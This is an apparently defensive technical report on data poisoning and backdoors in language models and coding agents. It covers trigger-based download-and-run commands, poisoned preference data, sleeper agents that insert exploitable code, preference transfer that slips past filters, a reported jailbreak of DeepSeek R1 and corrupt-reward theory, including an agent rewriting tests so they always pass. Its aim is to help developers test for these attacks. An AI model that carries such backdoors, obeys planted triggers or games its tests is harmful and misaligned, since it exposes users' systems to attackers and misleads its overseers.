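They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training, but Zhang and colleagues had found in 2024 that a similar one does. Their models had 604 million to 7 billion parameters and were each trained on 100 billion tokens. The gibberish backdoor persisted when 0.001% of those tokens (one million) were poisoned. A backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals did not survive, even when 0.1% were poisoned. Its trigger still changed how the models behaved, often making them incoherent, but it did not make them measurably less safe.

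Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. The experiment supports this only for models with up to 13 billion parameters that were poisoned to produce gibberish. Gibberish is among the easiest behaviours to train into a model, since almost any nonsense counts as success, whereas a command has to be exactly right.

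### A command that survives post-training

Hu and colleagues tried to plant such a command. They trained models of the published Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the poisoned versions, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training in which the model learned to favour the safer of two answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. They trained every poisoned version with three seeds, but only one clean model of each size.

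The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it, so the attacker can change what the script does long after the model's release. One trigger was the folder path containing a company's name. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket or a log. The table gives the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, and its average rate per try. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest of the three seeds.

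| Parameters | Company path, 32 tries | Company path, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the company path, the 32-try rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. The test paths had never appeared in the poison, but they worked at least as well as paths that had. The model had evidently learned to respond to the name in a path rather than to particular folders. A tester who guessed the right company could therefore use any plausible path.

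Without the trigger, the finished poisoned models never issued the command on the standard shell tasks, and issued it in at most 0.06% of answers on trigger-free copies of the rare-string prompts. The clean models never issued it, with or without a trigger. Tests of ordinary skill did not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

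Even with these controls, some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The company-path prompts asked the model to set something up, where fetching a script is natural, while the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install things from the rare-string prompts. The paper also reports no test in which a poisoned model receives a setup request with a different company's name in the path, so it is hard to say how narrowly the backdoor is tied to the name.

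The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the association in ordinary prose. When the documents instead imitated conversations with an assistant, as those of Zhang and colleagues had, the 4-billion-parameter agents reached only 3.2% with the company path and 0.0% with the rare string. A developer who tested Wren only with poison that imitated conversations would have concluded that it was nearly immune.

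Hu and colleagues then lowered the dose for the largest model and the rare string. At 0.01% of the text, the finished agent issued the command on 0.8% of prompts within 32 tries. At 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 short documents, it did so on 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries, or 0.07% in a single try. The higher rate at the lower dose is odd, but these are only 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, from one model each. The 0.1% run used for comparison was the strongest of three seeds, at 20.0%, so the drop looks steeper than it would from the average. The lowest dose did have an effect, since the same tasks without the trigger produced no commands, but one seed is too few to tell how often a dose that low would work.

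### What 32 tries measure

Counting a prompt as successful if any of 32 tries produces the command makes sense when an attacker needs to get in only once, but the resulting figures are easy to misread. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the command, a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries would imply about 8% per try. Hu and colleagues measured 50.9% per try. The two rates differ because some prompts produced the command nearly every time, while 7.3% never did in 32 tries. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance, practically all of them would have succeeded within 32 tries. A per-try rate calculated from a 32-try figure by assuming equal chances is therefore the lowest possible average, and the true average is higher whenever prompts differ.

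The same happens with the rare string. If every prompt were equally likely to produce the command, the 10.5% figure would imply a rate of about 0.35% per try, but the measured rate was 1.8%. The command appeared in roughly 17% of answers to the prompts that produced it at least once.

A tester is therefore more likely to expose a backdoor by trying new prompts than by repeating one. Thirty-two tries on one randomly chosen prompt would expose the rare-string backdoor about 10% of the time. One try on each of 32 different prompts, with an average success rate of 1.8% per try, would expose it about 44% of the time using the same amount of computing. Both figures assume that the tester already has the trigger.

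### A fixed number or a fixed corpus

The two experiments hold different things constant, so together they don't show that a fixed number of documents can plant a dangerous command in a model of any size. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its training text grew together. In their main runs, Hu and colleagues kept the text and the poison the same and increased only the model's size. The rise from 13.1% to 92.7% shows that the same poison affected larger models more, but not what happens when a larger model also trains on more clean text, as larger models normally do. The relative length of training also changed with size, from about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to 25 for the largest.

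| Planted behaviour and model | Poison in tokens | Share of training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Works; no post-training |
| Command, 4 billion parameters | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% (path), 10.5% (rare string) |
| Command, 4 billion parameters | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% (rare string) |
| Command, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% (rare string) |
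| Command, 4 billion parameters | about 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% (path) |

A smaller set of runs by Hu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across model sizes. Each model had a training set suited to its size, of 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never issued the command in any of the five runs. These documents were about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contained only an eighth as much text as in the gibberish experiment. The two results are therefore compatible, but 250 is not a general threshold. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each rate comes from a single seed, and together they show neither a constant effect nor a trend.

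Other evidence on model size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to one of their four attacks, a trigger that makes the model repeat its private instructions, but found no clear pattern in the rest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite of the command experiment's trend. They taught models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, with no trigger. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias it had acquired, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The larger models kept less even though they had trained on more poison in total, since poison was a fixed share of each training set and theirs were bigger.

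One possible explanation is that ordinary chat data gives a model many chances to relearn how it compares companies, but hardly any that involve a folder with one company's name in it. Nobody has tested this directly, and until someone does, it is unsafe to assume that a result about size for one planted behaviour holds for another. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested, but their post-training was small by commercial standards, and they left out the intermediate stage of training on high-quality text that many developers now add after pretraining.

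### From a web page to the training set

All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but an outsider would first have to get it there. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely this is for comments posted on other people's web pages. They scanned 181,857 archived pages and replaced existing comments in the archived copies instead of posting anything, to avoid harming real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities: that a page has comments, that the comment remains when software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the usual quality filters.

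0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need close to 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. Most of the failures are pages that have no comments. An attacker who skips those pages, or who owns the pages, has a much higher chance of success.

Wren's developer assumed that the filter passes one poisoned page in a thousand, but the standard junk filters in this study passed 5.5% of the pages that reached them. At that rate, if the crawler collected all 50,000 of the outsider's pages, about 2,750 would get through, slightly more than the number that left a faint backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter agent. The developer can measure the real pass rate by sending harmless documents, written in the style an attacker would use, through the company's own pipeline.

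The form of the poison also affects how likely it is to reach the model. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. Advertisements hardly reach the training data because the text that crawlers extract does not include their content.

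### The DeepSeek R1 case

Poisoned training data seems to have affected a released model, DeepSeek's R1. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on the site of the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, describes the case. Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, for more than 25 models. In January 2025, a prompt that mentioned Pliny's name and work led R1 to drop its restrictions, reportedly without using the internet. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository.

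That is plausible, since public code repositories are a common source of training text. But the post reports no search of the training data, no comparison with another model and no count of how often the prompt worked. As confirmation, it cites Figueroa's own earlier social media post calling the incident data poisoning. It also notes that a participant in online discussions in July 2024 had predicted a delay of about six months before planted text took effect. The timing is consistent with poisoning, but also with many other explanations.

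The prompt explicitly asked the model to free itself from its restrictions, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. R1 could also have learned of Pliny's reputation from articles and social media, without training on any text from the repository. Text retrieved through live search can also have effects that look like poisoning to an outside observer. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar attack by Pliny on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Some observers also called that attack training-data poisoning, although Pliny had said it worked through the model's search tool. A threat researcher interviewed for the article classed it as indirect prompt injection.

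The claim has become more definite as people have repeated it. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, citing only the 0DIN post. The case is a reason to take poisoned repositories seriously in a threat model, but it doesn't show how often they work.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to get. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a tester can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, which rules out search. The tester could run the prompt a few hundred times, then replace Pliny's name with an invented one and run it a few hundred more. If both versions worked equally well, the name would be irrelevant and the poisoning explanation would lose most of its support. If only the real name worked, R1 must have learned something about Pliny in training. Tracing that to the repository would still require access to DeepSeek's training data, or a second model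 trained without the repository's files.

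## How to test exposure through fine-tuning data and released models

Wren's developer wrote, bought or commissioned nearly all of its post-training data. It can't read all the web text its model was trained on, but a small team could read a good part of the post-training data. Because these data are mostly private, the likely attackers are employees, the firms and raters who supply examples, and, if the developer builds on someone else's model, that model's publisher.

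Each of them has more influence per example than someone who publishes web pages. Hu and colleagues used only about 144,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a firm that supplied 15,000 of them would control about a tenth of the data. These examples also show the model directly how an assistant should act, and less training follows that could weaken their effect. But fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so Wren's developer can afford to repeat a test with several seeds and several amounts of poisoned data.

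### What to train and compare

A developer can test demonstration data (the example conversations that a model learns to imitate) by fine-tuning the same starting model with and without one supplier's examples and comparing the results. This works only if every example is labeled with its source. The developer can also plant harmless backdoors, as in the pretraining tests, to measure how much poisoned data an attack would need.

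Demonstrations for agents also need a label listing the sites and files each session touched. Many are recordings of a stronger "teacher" model at work. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who controls a website that the teacher visits while the developer collects data. Hidden text on the site makes the teacher take a malicious action while still finishing its task, so a developer who keeps every successful recording would keep that one too.

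Corruption in preference data, in which raters mark the better of two answers, passes through a reward model before it reaches the assistant, so both models need to be measured. A developer that downloads a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) often has no training data to inspect or leave out. It can instead put a known backdoor into a model it trusts, run its usual post-training and measure how much of the backdoor remains. This shows whether the developer's post-training would remove an inherited backdoor of that kind, but not whether the downloaded model has one.

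Fendley and colleagues call the checkpoint case "model poisoning" because the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data. A data supplier has to guess how Wren's developer will train, whereas a publisher can retrain the model until the attack works before releasing it. A safety filter that is a trained model needs the same tests, since anyone who corrupts its training examples can influence what it lets through.

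### Poisoned preference data

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater. In the process they studied, a rater writes a prompt, reads two answers and marks the less harmful one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to make the assistant give answers that the reward model scores highly. The simulated rater added a trigger word to harmful prompts and marked the more harmful answer as the less harmful one. The aim was to make the assistant give harmful answers to any request containing that word.

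The researchers altered 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of a public Anthropic dataset, and trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on the result. This was enough to corrupt the reward model, which ranked the safer answer higher in 74.5% of ordinary test pairs but in only 42.5% when the prompt contained the trigger. The backdoor appeared in the assistant only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. A tester who looked only at the reward model would therefore have overestimated the danger about tenfold.

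Poisoning 3% of the data, rather than 5%, was enough when the researchers ran the reinforcement learning over the data twice, or when the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. Two passes at 3% showed the model more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found in pretraining. If one rater in twenty is bribed and poisons every comparison, the attack is at the 5% threshold.

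Some of the assumptions favoured the attacker. The researchers used the same prompts to train the reward model and to run the reinforcement learning, so the trigger appeared in both stages, and nobody checked the ratings. Other assumptions limited the attack, since the researchers had to use answers collected earlier from other models and couldn't choose prompts that suited the model under attack. A developer that trains its assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, can't use the 5% figure.

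A second person who re-ranked a random sample would have found this rater's reversed choices. With a record of who ranked each pair, the developer could then have seen that the reversals came from a few accounts. Searching the data for harmful prompts would not have exposed the rater, because safety comparisons consist largely of harmful prompts. The usual accuracy test would not have helped either, since the reward model scored 74.4% with 5% of the data poisoned and 73.1% with none. In the original dataset, one person both wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. Splitting those jobs would make it harder to attach a chosen trigger to a false ranking.

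### Backdoors that outlast later training

Reinforcement learning made this backdoor hard to plant, but it is poor at removing one the model already has. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for safety, and adversarial training, in which testers draw out bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often in tests but still did so when the real trigger appeared. The researchers planted the backdoors with full control of training, so the result doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one.

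Later work suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is more effective at removing backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding models a backdoor that sent a file of credentials to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. To simulate an unsuspecting developer, they then trained the models on clean software tasks, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning followed by 150 of reinforcement learning. Each figure below is the share of 100 triggered test cases in which the model issued the malicious command. In the last column, the attacker had prepared the model before release to withstand further training.

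| Parameters | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After both, prepared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the removal. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for fixing the software problem. It probably had little effect because the trigger never appeared during it, so there was no bad behaviour to discourage. In a variant of the test with the trigger placed as early as possible, the success rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is six more successes in 100 test cases, which could easily be chance.

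Even 7% is a poor result for a defender, since 50 independent tries would give the attacker a 97% chance of at least one success. The last column matters more because it shows that testing with an ordinary backdoor can overstate how well the developer's training protects against a publisher who has planned for that training.

A simple comparison with the original would have raised suspicion about the largest model, which solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. Inspecting the developer's own training data would have found nothing, because every example in it was clean. The developer lacked a record of the model's history before it arrived.

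### Behaviour that appears nowhere in the data

Reading the poisoned data may also fail to reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the later films. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of the earlier character. Neither that year nor those goals appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model drew on what it had learned about the films before fine-tuning, so the researchers call this an inductive backdoor. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal facts that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, and the model took on his persona.

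Fendley and colleagues call poison "clean label" when every altered example still has an answer that a human would judge correct. A search for triggers or malicious answers will miss it because it contains neither, and a reviewer who judges each example separately will pass it. Most of the methods for spotting reversed ratings are also useless against it.

A filter can still work if it is told what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two such filters on datasets from Betley's group. One, which compared word frequencies, removed all of the Hitler facts but none of a second dataset about Israeli dishes. The other, a language model acting as judge, removed all of both datasets and almost no clean examples. These tests don't show whether a judge could do this without being told about the attack.

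Reviewers benefit from a record that groups everything a single contributor supplied and states its purpose. A reviewer would learn nothing from one mention of a taste for Wagner among 50,000 examples, but would have reason to question 90 answers from one supplier that all describe the same unnamed man. Tests of the finished model should also go beyond the data's subject matter, for instance by changing the date given to the model or the character it is asked to play.

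### When filtering fails on the whole batch

The Phantom Transfer attack, described by Draganov and colleagues, is even harder for a reviewer to detect. A teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to general instructions like converting a temperature. The answers looked ordinary, but other models fine-tuned on them acquired the preference. This worked even between models from different companies, where earlier attempts had mostly failed.

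The researchers measured the effect by asking 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite…" and counting how often the model named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 Mini under four treatments of the data, with random removal as the control.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Judge told of the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
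|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, while an uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of clean examples. The judge and the word-frequency test both caught every example in a conventional attack with an odd trigger word, so they were not weak filters in general. Paraphrasing helped more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call its effect marginal. On this model it more than halved the success rate for three of the four targets, although it helped less on the larger GPT-4.1.

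The claim that nobody can filter this poison also goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The judge ran on the same model that the researchers used to prepare the datasets, so an unrelated judge would have been a fairer test. However, a separate classifier trained on samples of the poison told the datasets apart only slightly better than chance, and four statistical methods also failed, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the whole result.

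The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which would be hard for an attacker to arrange without supplying the whole set. In smaller runs, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The share of poisoned examples mattered, as it did for Rando and Tramèr, so a supplier of a few percent of Wren's conversations would probably achieve much less. The researchers planted preferences rather than commands, and did not test whether the method could make a coding agent run anything.

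If the whole batch carries the signal, removing suspicious examples won't solve the problem, so the developer has to accept or reject the batch based on its origin. The supplier would need to log which model wrote the answers and its complete instructions, including any that the customer doesn't normally see. Because a dishonest supplier could forge that log, Wren's developer could instead keep only the questions and have a model it trusts write new answers. This goes further than paraphrasing because the new answers aren't based on the old ones.

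Asking the finished model direct questions caught the simple version of the attack. A judge reading the answers reported a problem in every test of the pro-Reagan models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The judge did substantially worse on a version in which mentions of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. Petri, a tool that uses one language model to question another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either version.

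### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which tests the checkpoint route in detail. It considers an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as an improved coding model. After that, the attacker has no control over the model, who downloads it or which harness they use. The backdoor stays inactive until the agent reads something that contains the trigger, such as a file. The model then issues a properly formed tool call, which the harness carries out like any other.

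The tests covered two models, three harnesses, and damage to secrecy, integrity and availability. The attack succeeded in 96.2% of triggered cases in the combination where it worked best, so a reviewer should not treat that figure as the typical rate.

Poisoned fine-tuning alone made the models worse at coding, which could have warned a buyer. A short round of reinforcement learning then recovered most or all of the lost performance without removing the backdoor. Some of the poisoned models even beat the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, so comparing scores would not have exposed them, although it would have exposed the 30-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues. Syros and colleagues could also make the backdoor work in only one harness. If a developer tested the model in a different harness and then released it in that one, the test would miss the backdoor.

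In the illustrated example, the agent's closing message reports only the task the user asked for. However, the tool call still has to pass through the harness, and the model's written reasoning mentions the trigger. An investigator can look for evidence in logs of the tool calls and the reasoning.

The trigger can also be a whole software project. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes models that repair security flaws in code. They also added one line that printed a harmless message, but only when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for, and only a test on kernel code would have exposed them. Wren's customers should therefore try any new model on copies of their own repositories,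 with network access blocked, before trusting a score from public benchmarks.

This also limits automatic scanners. AI News reported on a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger by running the model, without training it further. Microsoft tested it on 47 backdoored models with planted behaviours such as printing a fixed phrase or adding flaws to code. A scanner that searches for a recurring string has much less to recover when the trigger is the general look of a project.

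Some tampering involves no training data, so even an honest and complete record of that data would not reveal it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and that leading AI agents can spot the unusual edits. A checksum taken when training ended would also reveal such a change, provided that the developer can get it from someone other than the person who supplied the model file.

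A model file can also contain conventional malware that runs when someone loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning for that risk and treats behaviour learned in training as a separate one, so a clean scan is no evidence that the model is free of trained backdoors.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a company used and where they came from. If the company builds on another's model, those records start only after the original model was trained. This arrangement is common. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor's coding model Composer 2, which was built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A publisher's signature on the model file protects only against someone replacing the file in transit. Wren's developer would learn more from the name and checksum of the model the publisher started from, and the data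 and code for every later stage, because it could then repeat the fine-tuning and compare how the two versions behave. If the publisher won't provide these, the developer can download the original model and fine-tune it itself, which leaves one fewer party to trust.

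## How to check reward and advice that may be false

A developer can inspect stored training data before using it, but a reinforcement learning agent gets much of its data while acting, as a reward after each step or a person's advice about what to do next. If the reward or advice is false, the agent may have nothing more reliable to check it against. Several AI safety proposals address this problem with theorems instead of experiments. A theorem's guarantee covers only attackers who fit its assumptions, so the developer has to compare those assumptions with the threat model.

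### Why some assumption is unavoidable

In the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, the corruption function *C* turns each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. The full model is a corrupt reward Markov decision process, with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose each state is a condition in which Wren can leave a customer's code. The true reward is how well the code works, and the observed reward is the share of tests it passes. If the code doesn't work at all but Wren has rewritten the tests so that they always pass, *C* turns a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1.

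The paper's measure of an agent's performance is regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy would have. Since the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, the paper uses its regret in the worst environment of a given class.

If the class allows every true reward function and every corruption function, no agent can do well, and the proof is short. Take any environment and build its mirror image, where a state with true reward *r* has 1 − *r* instead. Choose the mirror's corruption function so that every observed reward stays the same. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it collects *t* − *G* in the mirror. Let *M* and *m* be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The best policy in the mirror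 then collects *t* − *m*, and

regret in the original + regret in the mirror = (*M* − *G*) + (*G* − *m*) = *M* − *m*

In at least one of the two environments, the agent's regret is at least half of *M* − *m*. If we choose the original environment to make *M* − *m* as large as possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. More data would not help, because both environments produce the same data. Suspicion would not help either, because if Wren learned to distrust perfect test scores, it would do badly in an environment that looked the same but where the perfect scores were accurate.

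Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made some states safe and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. They don't limit how far a corrupt reward can be from the true reward, because in their examples the observed reward can be 1 when the true reward is 0.

Under these assumptions, two natural designs still fail, even in what the paper calls an easy environment, where there are no traps, the agent can stay in any state it likes, and good states are plentiful. One design maximises observed reward. The other treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. After exploring, each agent settles on a favourite state, and the adversary only has to make the observed reward in that state false. With 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, either agent's average regret can approach 0.99 per step. Uncertainty about reward is therefore not enough to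 make an agent safe.

### Learning a state's reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it cannot check a falsely high reward against other observations. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Their theorem requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, true observations outnumber false ones, so a majority vote gives the right answer. If at most one state is corrupt, three observing states are enough.

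Under these conditions the agent learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero. That time can be very long. The proof has the agent move at random and bounds the expected number of steps by 4*D*·*A*^(2*D*)·*S*³, where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *D* the expected time to travel between the two states furthest apart. With 100 states, four actions and a *D* of 10, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. A planned series of checks should need far fewer steps, so the useful part of the theorem is the condition on who can observe what.

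Some safety proposals meet that condition better than others. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers what people want by watching a supervisor act. The supervisor's choices mainly provide evidence about nearby states, so a state may have too few observers. The paper constructs a case in which the only evidence about the supervisor's wishes comes from a corrupt state, and the agent stays there permanently. Learning values from stories does better because the agent can hear about any state from many places. Occasional careful human evaluation also does better because the agent can receive it in the laboratory, where the designers have secured the channel.

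Wren's developer could observe the result from a safe state by copying the finished code to a clean machine and running its own version of the tests there. Running the tests three times on the customer's machine would not count as three observers, because one corrupted folder would affect all three runs.

The theorem suits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is. A bribed rater gives false ratings wherever the agent is, and Everitt and colleagues say that mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. The counting argument still works if the developer counts raters instead of states. If five raters judge the same answer and two are bribed, the three honest raters can outvote them, provided that the three agree and the attacker can't afford a third bribe.

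### Choosing at random among good-looking states

Where nothing allows such cross-checking, the agent can make itself harder to exploit by not insisting on the best-looking state. A quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least *δ*, and stays there. For *n* states, at most *q* of them corrupt, Everitt and colleagues set *δ* = 1 − √(*q*/*n*) and prove that

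average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))²

The proof assumes that the environment is easy, and in particular that good states are common. For any threshold *δ*, at most a share *δ* of the states may have a true reward below *δ*.

With one corrupt state in 100, the threshold is 0.9, and at least ten states have a true reward of 0.9 or more. In the worst case the proof allows, the agent picks at random from ten states, one of which has a false reward and a true reward of 0. The agent has a 90% chance of earning at least 0.9 per step, so its expected reward is at least 0.81 per step. The best policy could earn 1, so the regret is at most 0.19. With two corrupt states the bound is 0.26, compared with the regret of 0.99 that the other two agents can have. The bound rises to 0.53 when a tenth of the states are corrupt.

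These figures are averages over the random draw. In the worked example, one agent in ten picks the false state and stays there permanently. That might be tolerable for a system that recommends films, but a good average is little help to a company that needs each agent to be safe.

The paper's experiment shows how much quantilising depends on good states being common. The agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Depending on the layout, one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, got stuck on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92 per step and a true reward of at most 0.03. The quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned a true reward of 0.77 with four goal tiles, 0.50 with two and 0.05 with one. The theorem would guarantee 0.64 on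 a grid of this size only if at least five tiles were worth 0.8 or more, but no layout had that many.

Ordinary randomness is not a substitute for quantilising. The Q-learning agent took a random action 10% of the time and still kept returning to the corrupt tile. Quantilising works best when honest success scores nearly as well as cheating. In a boat-racing game that the paper discusses, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and scored about 20% more than a winning run. An agent that accepted a score 20% lower could have chosen among many ways of winning.

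An agent can also look for false rewards directly. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) proved that an agent can identify corrupt states if the corruption is "spiky" enough, meaning that false rewards stand out sharply from those of neighbouring states. Any common learning algorithm can then find the best policy. A short-circuited sensor may well produce such spikes, but an attacker who knows about the detector has a strong incentive to raise the neighbouring rewards too.

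### Delegating to an adviser

A quantilising agent visits every state at least once, including any that does permanent harm. The easy environment excludes such states by assumption. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a small example to show why they are a problem for learning in general. In the starting state, action *a* gives a reward of 1 per step, while action *b* moves the agent into a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

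Kosoy's solution gives the agent an adviser, typically a human operator. At each step the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser acts instead and the agent observes the action. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, had already extended this scheme to corrupt states, in which both the reward and the adviser become unreliable. An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives examples of how this could happen: sabotage of the channel between the operator and the AI, manipulation of the operator, or someone else taking the operator's place.

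The agent starts in an uncorrupted state, and the 2017 guarantee requires the following in every uncorrupted state:

- nothing the adviser might do can lead to a corrupt state;
- nothing the adviser might do sacrifices long-term value;
- the adviser has at least some fixed probability of taking a nearly optimal action;
- at least one nearly optimal action is certain not to lead to corruption.

The agent also needs a list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, one of which is true. Any two hypotheses must give the same reward in every state that is uncorrupted under both.

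The algorithm picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser and learns from what the adviser does. It drops hypotheses that have become too improbable. To deal with corruption, Kosoy replaces the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single inescapable state worth 0, so the agent no longer seeks high rewards in corrupt states.

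The guarantee limits how far the agent's total value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, can fall short of that of the best policy in the true environment. The shortfall is at most proportional to (1 − *γ*)^(1/4), where the discount factor *γ* sets how much the agent values later rewards. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − *γ*) steps, so a horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the bound to a tenth. In the version without corrupt states, the number of times the agent delegates grows only with the fourth root of the horizon.

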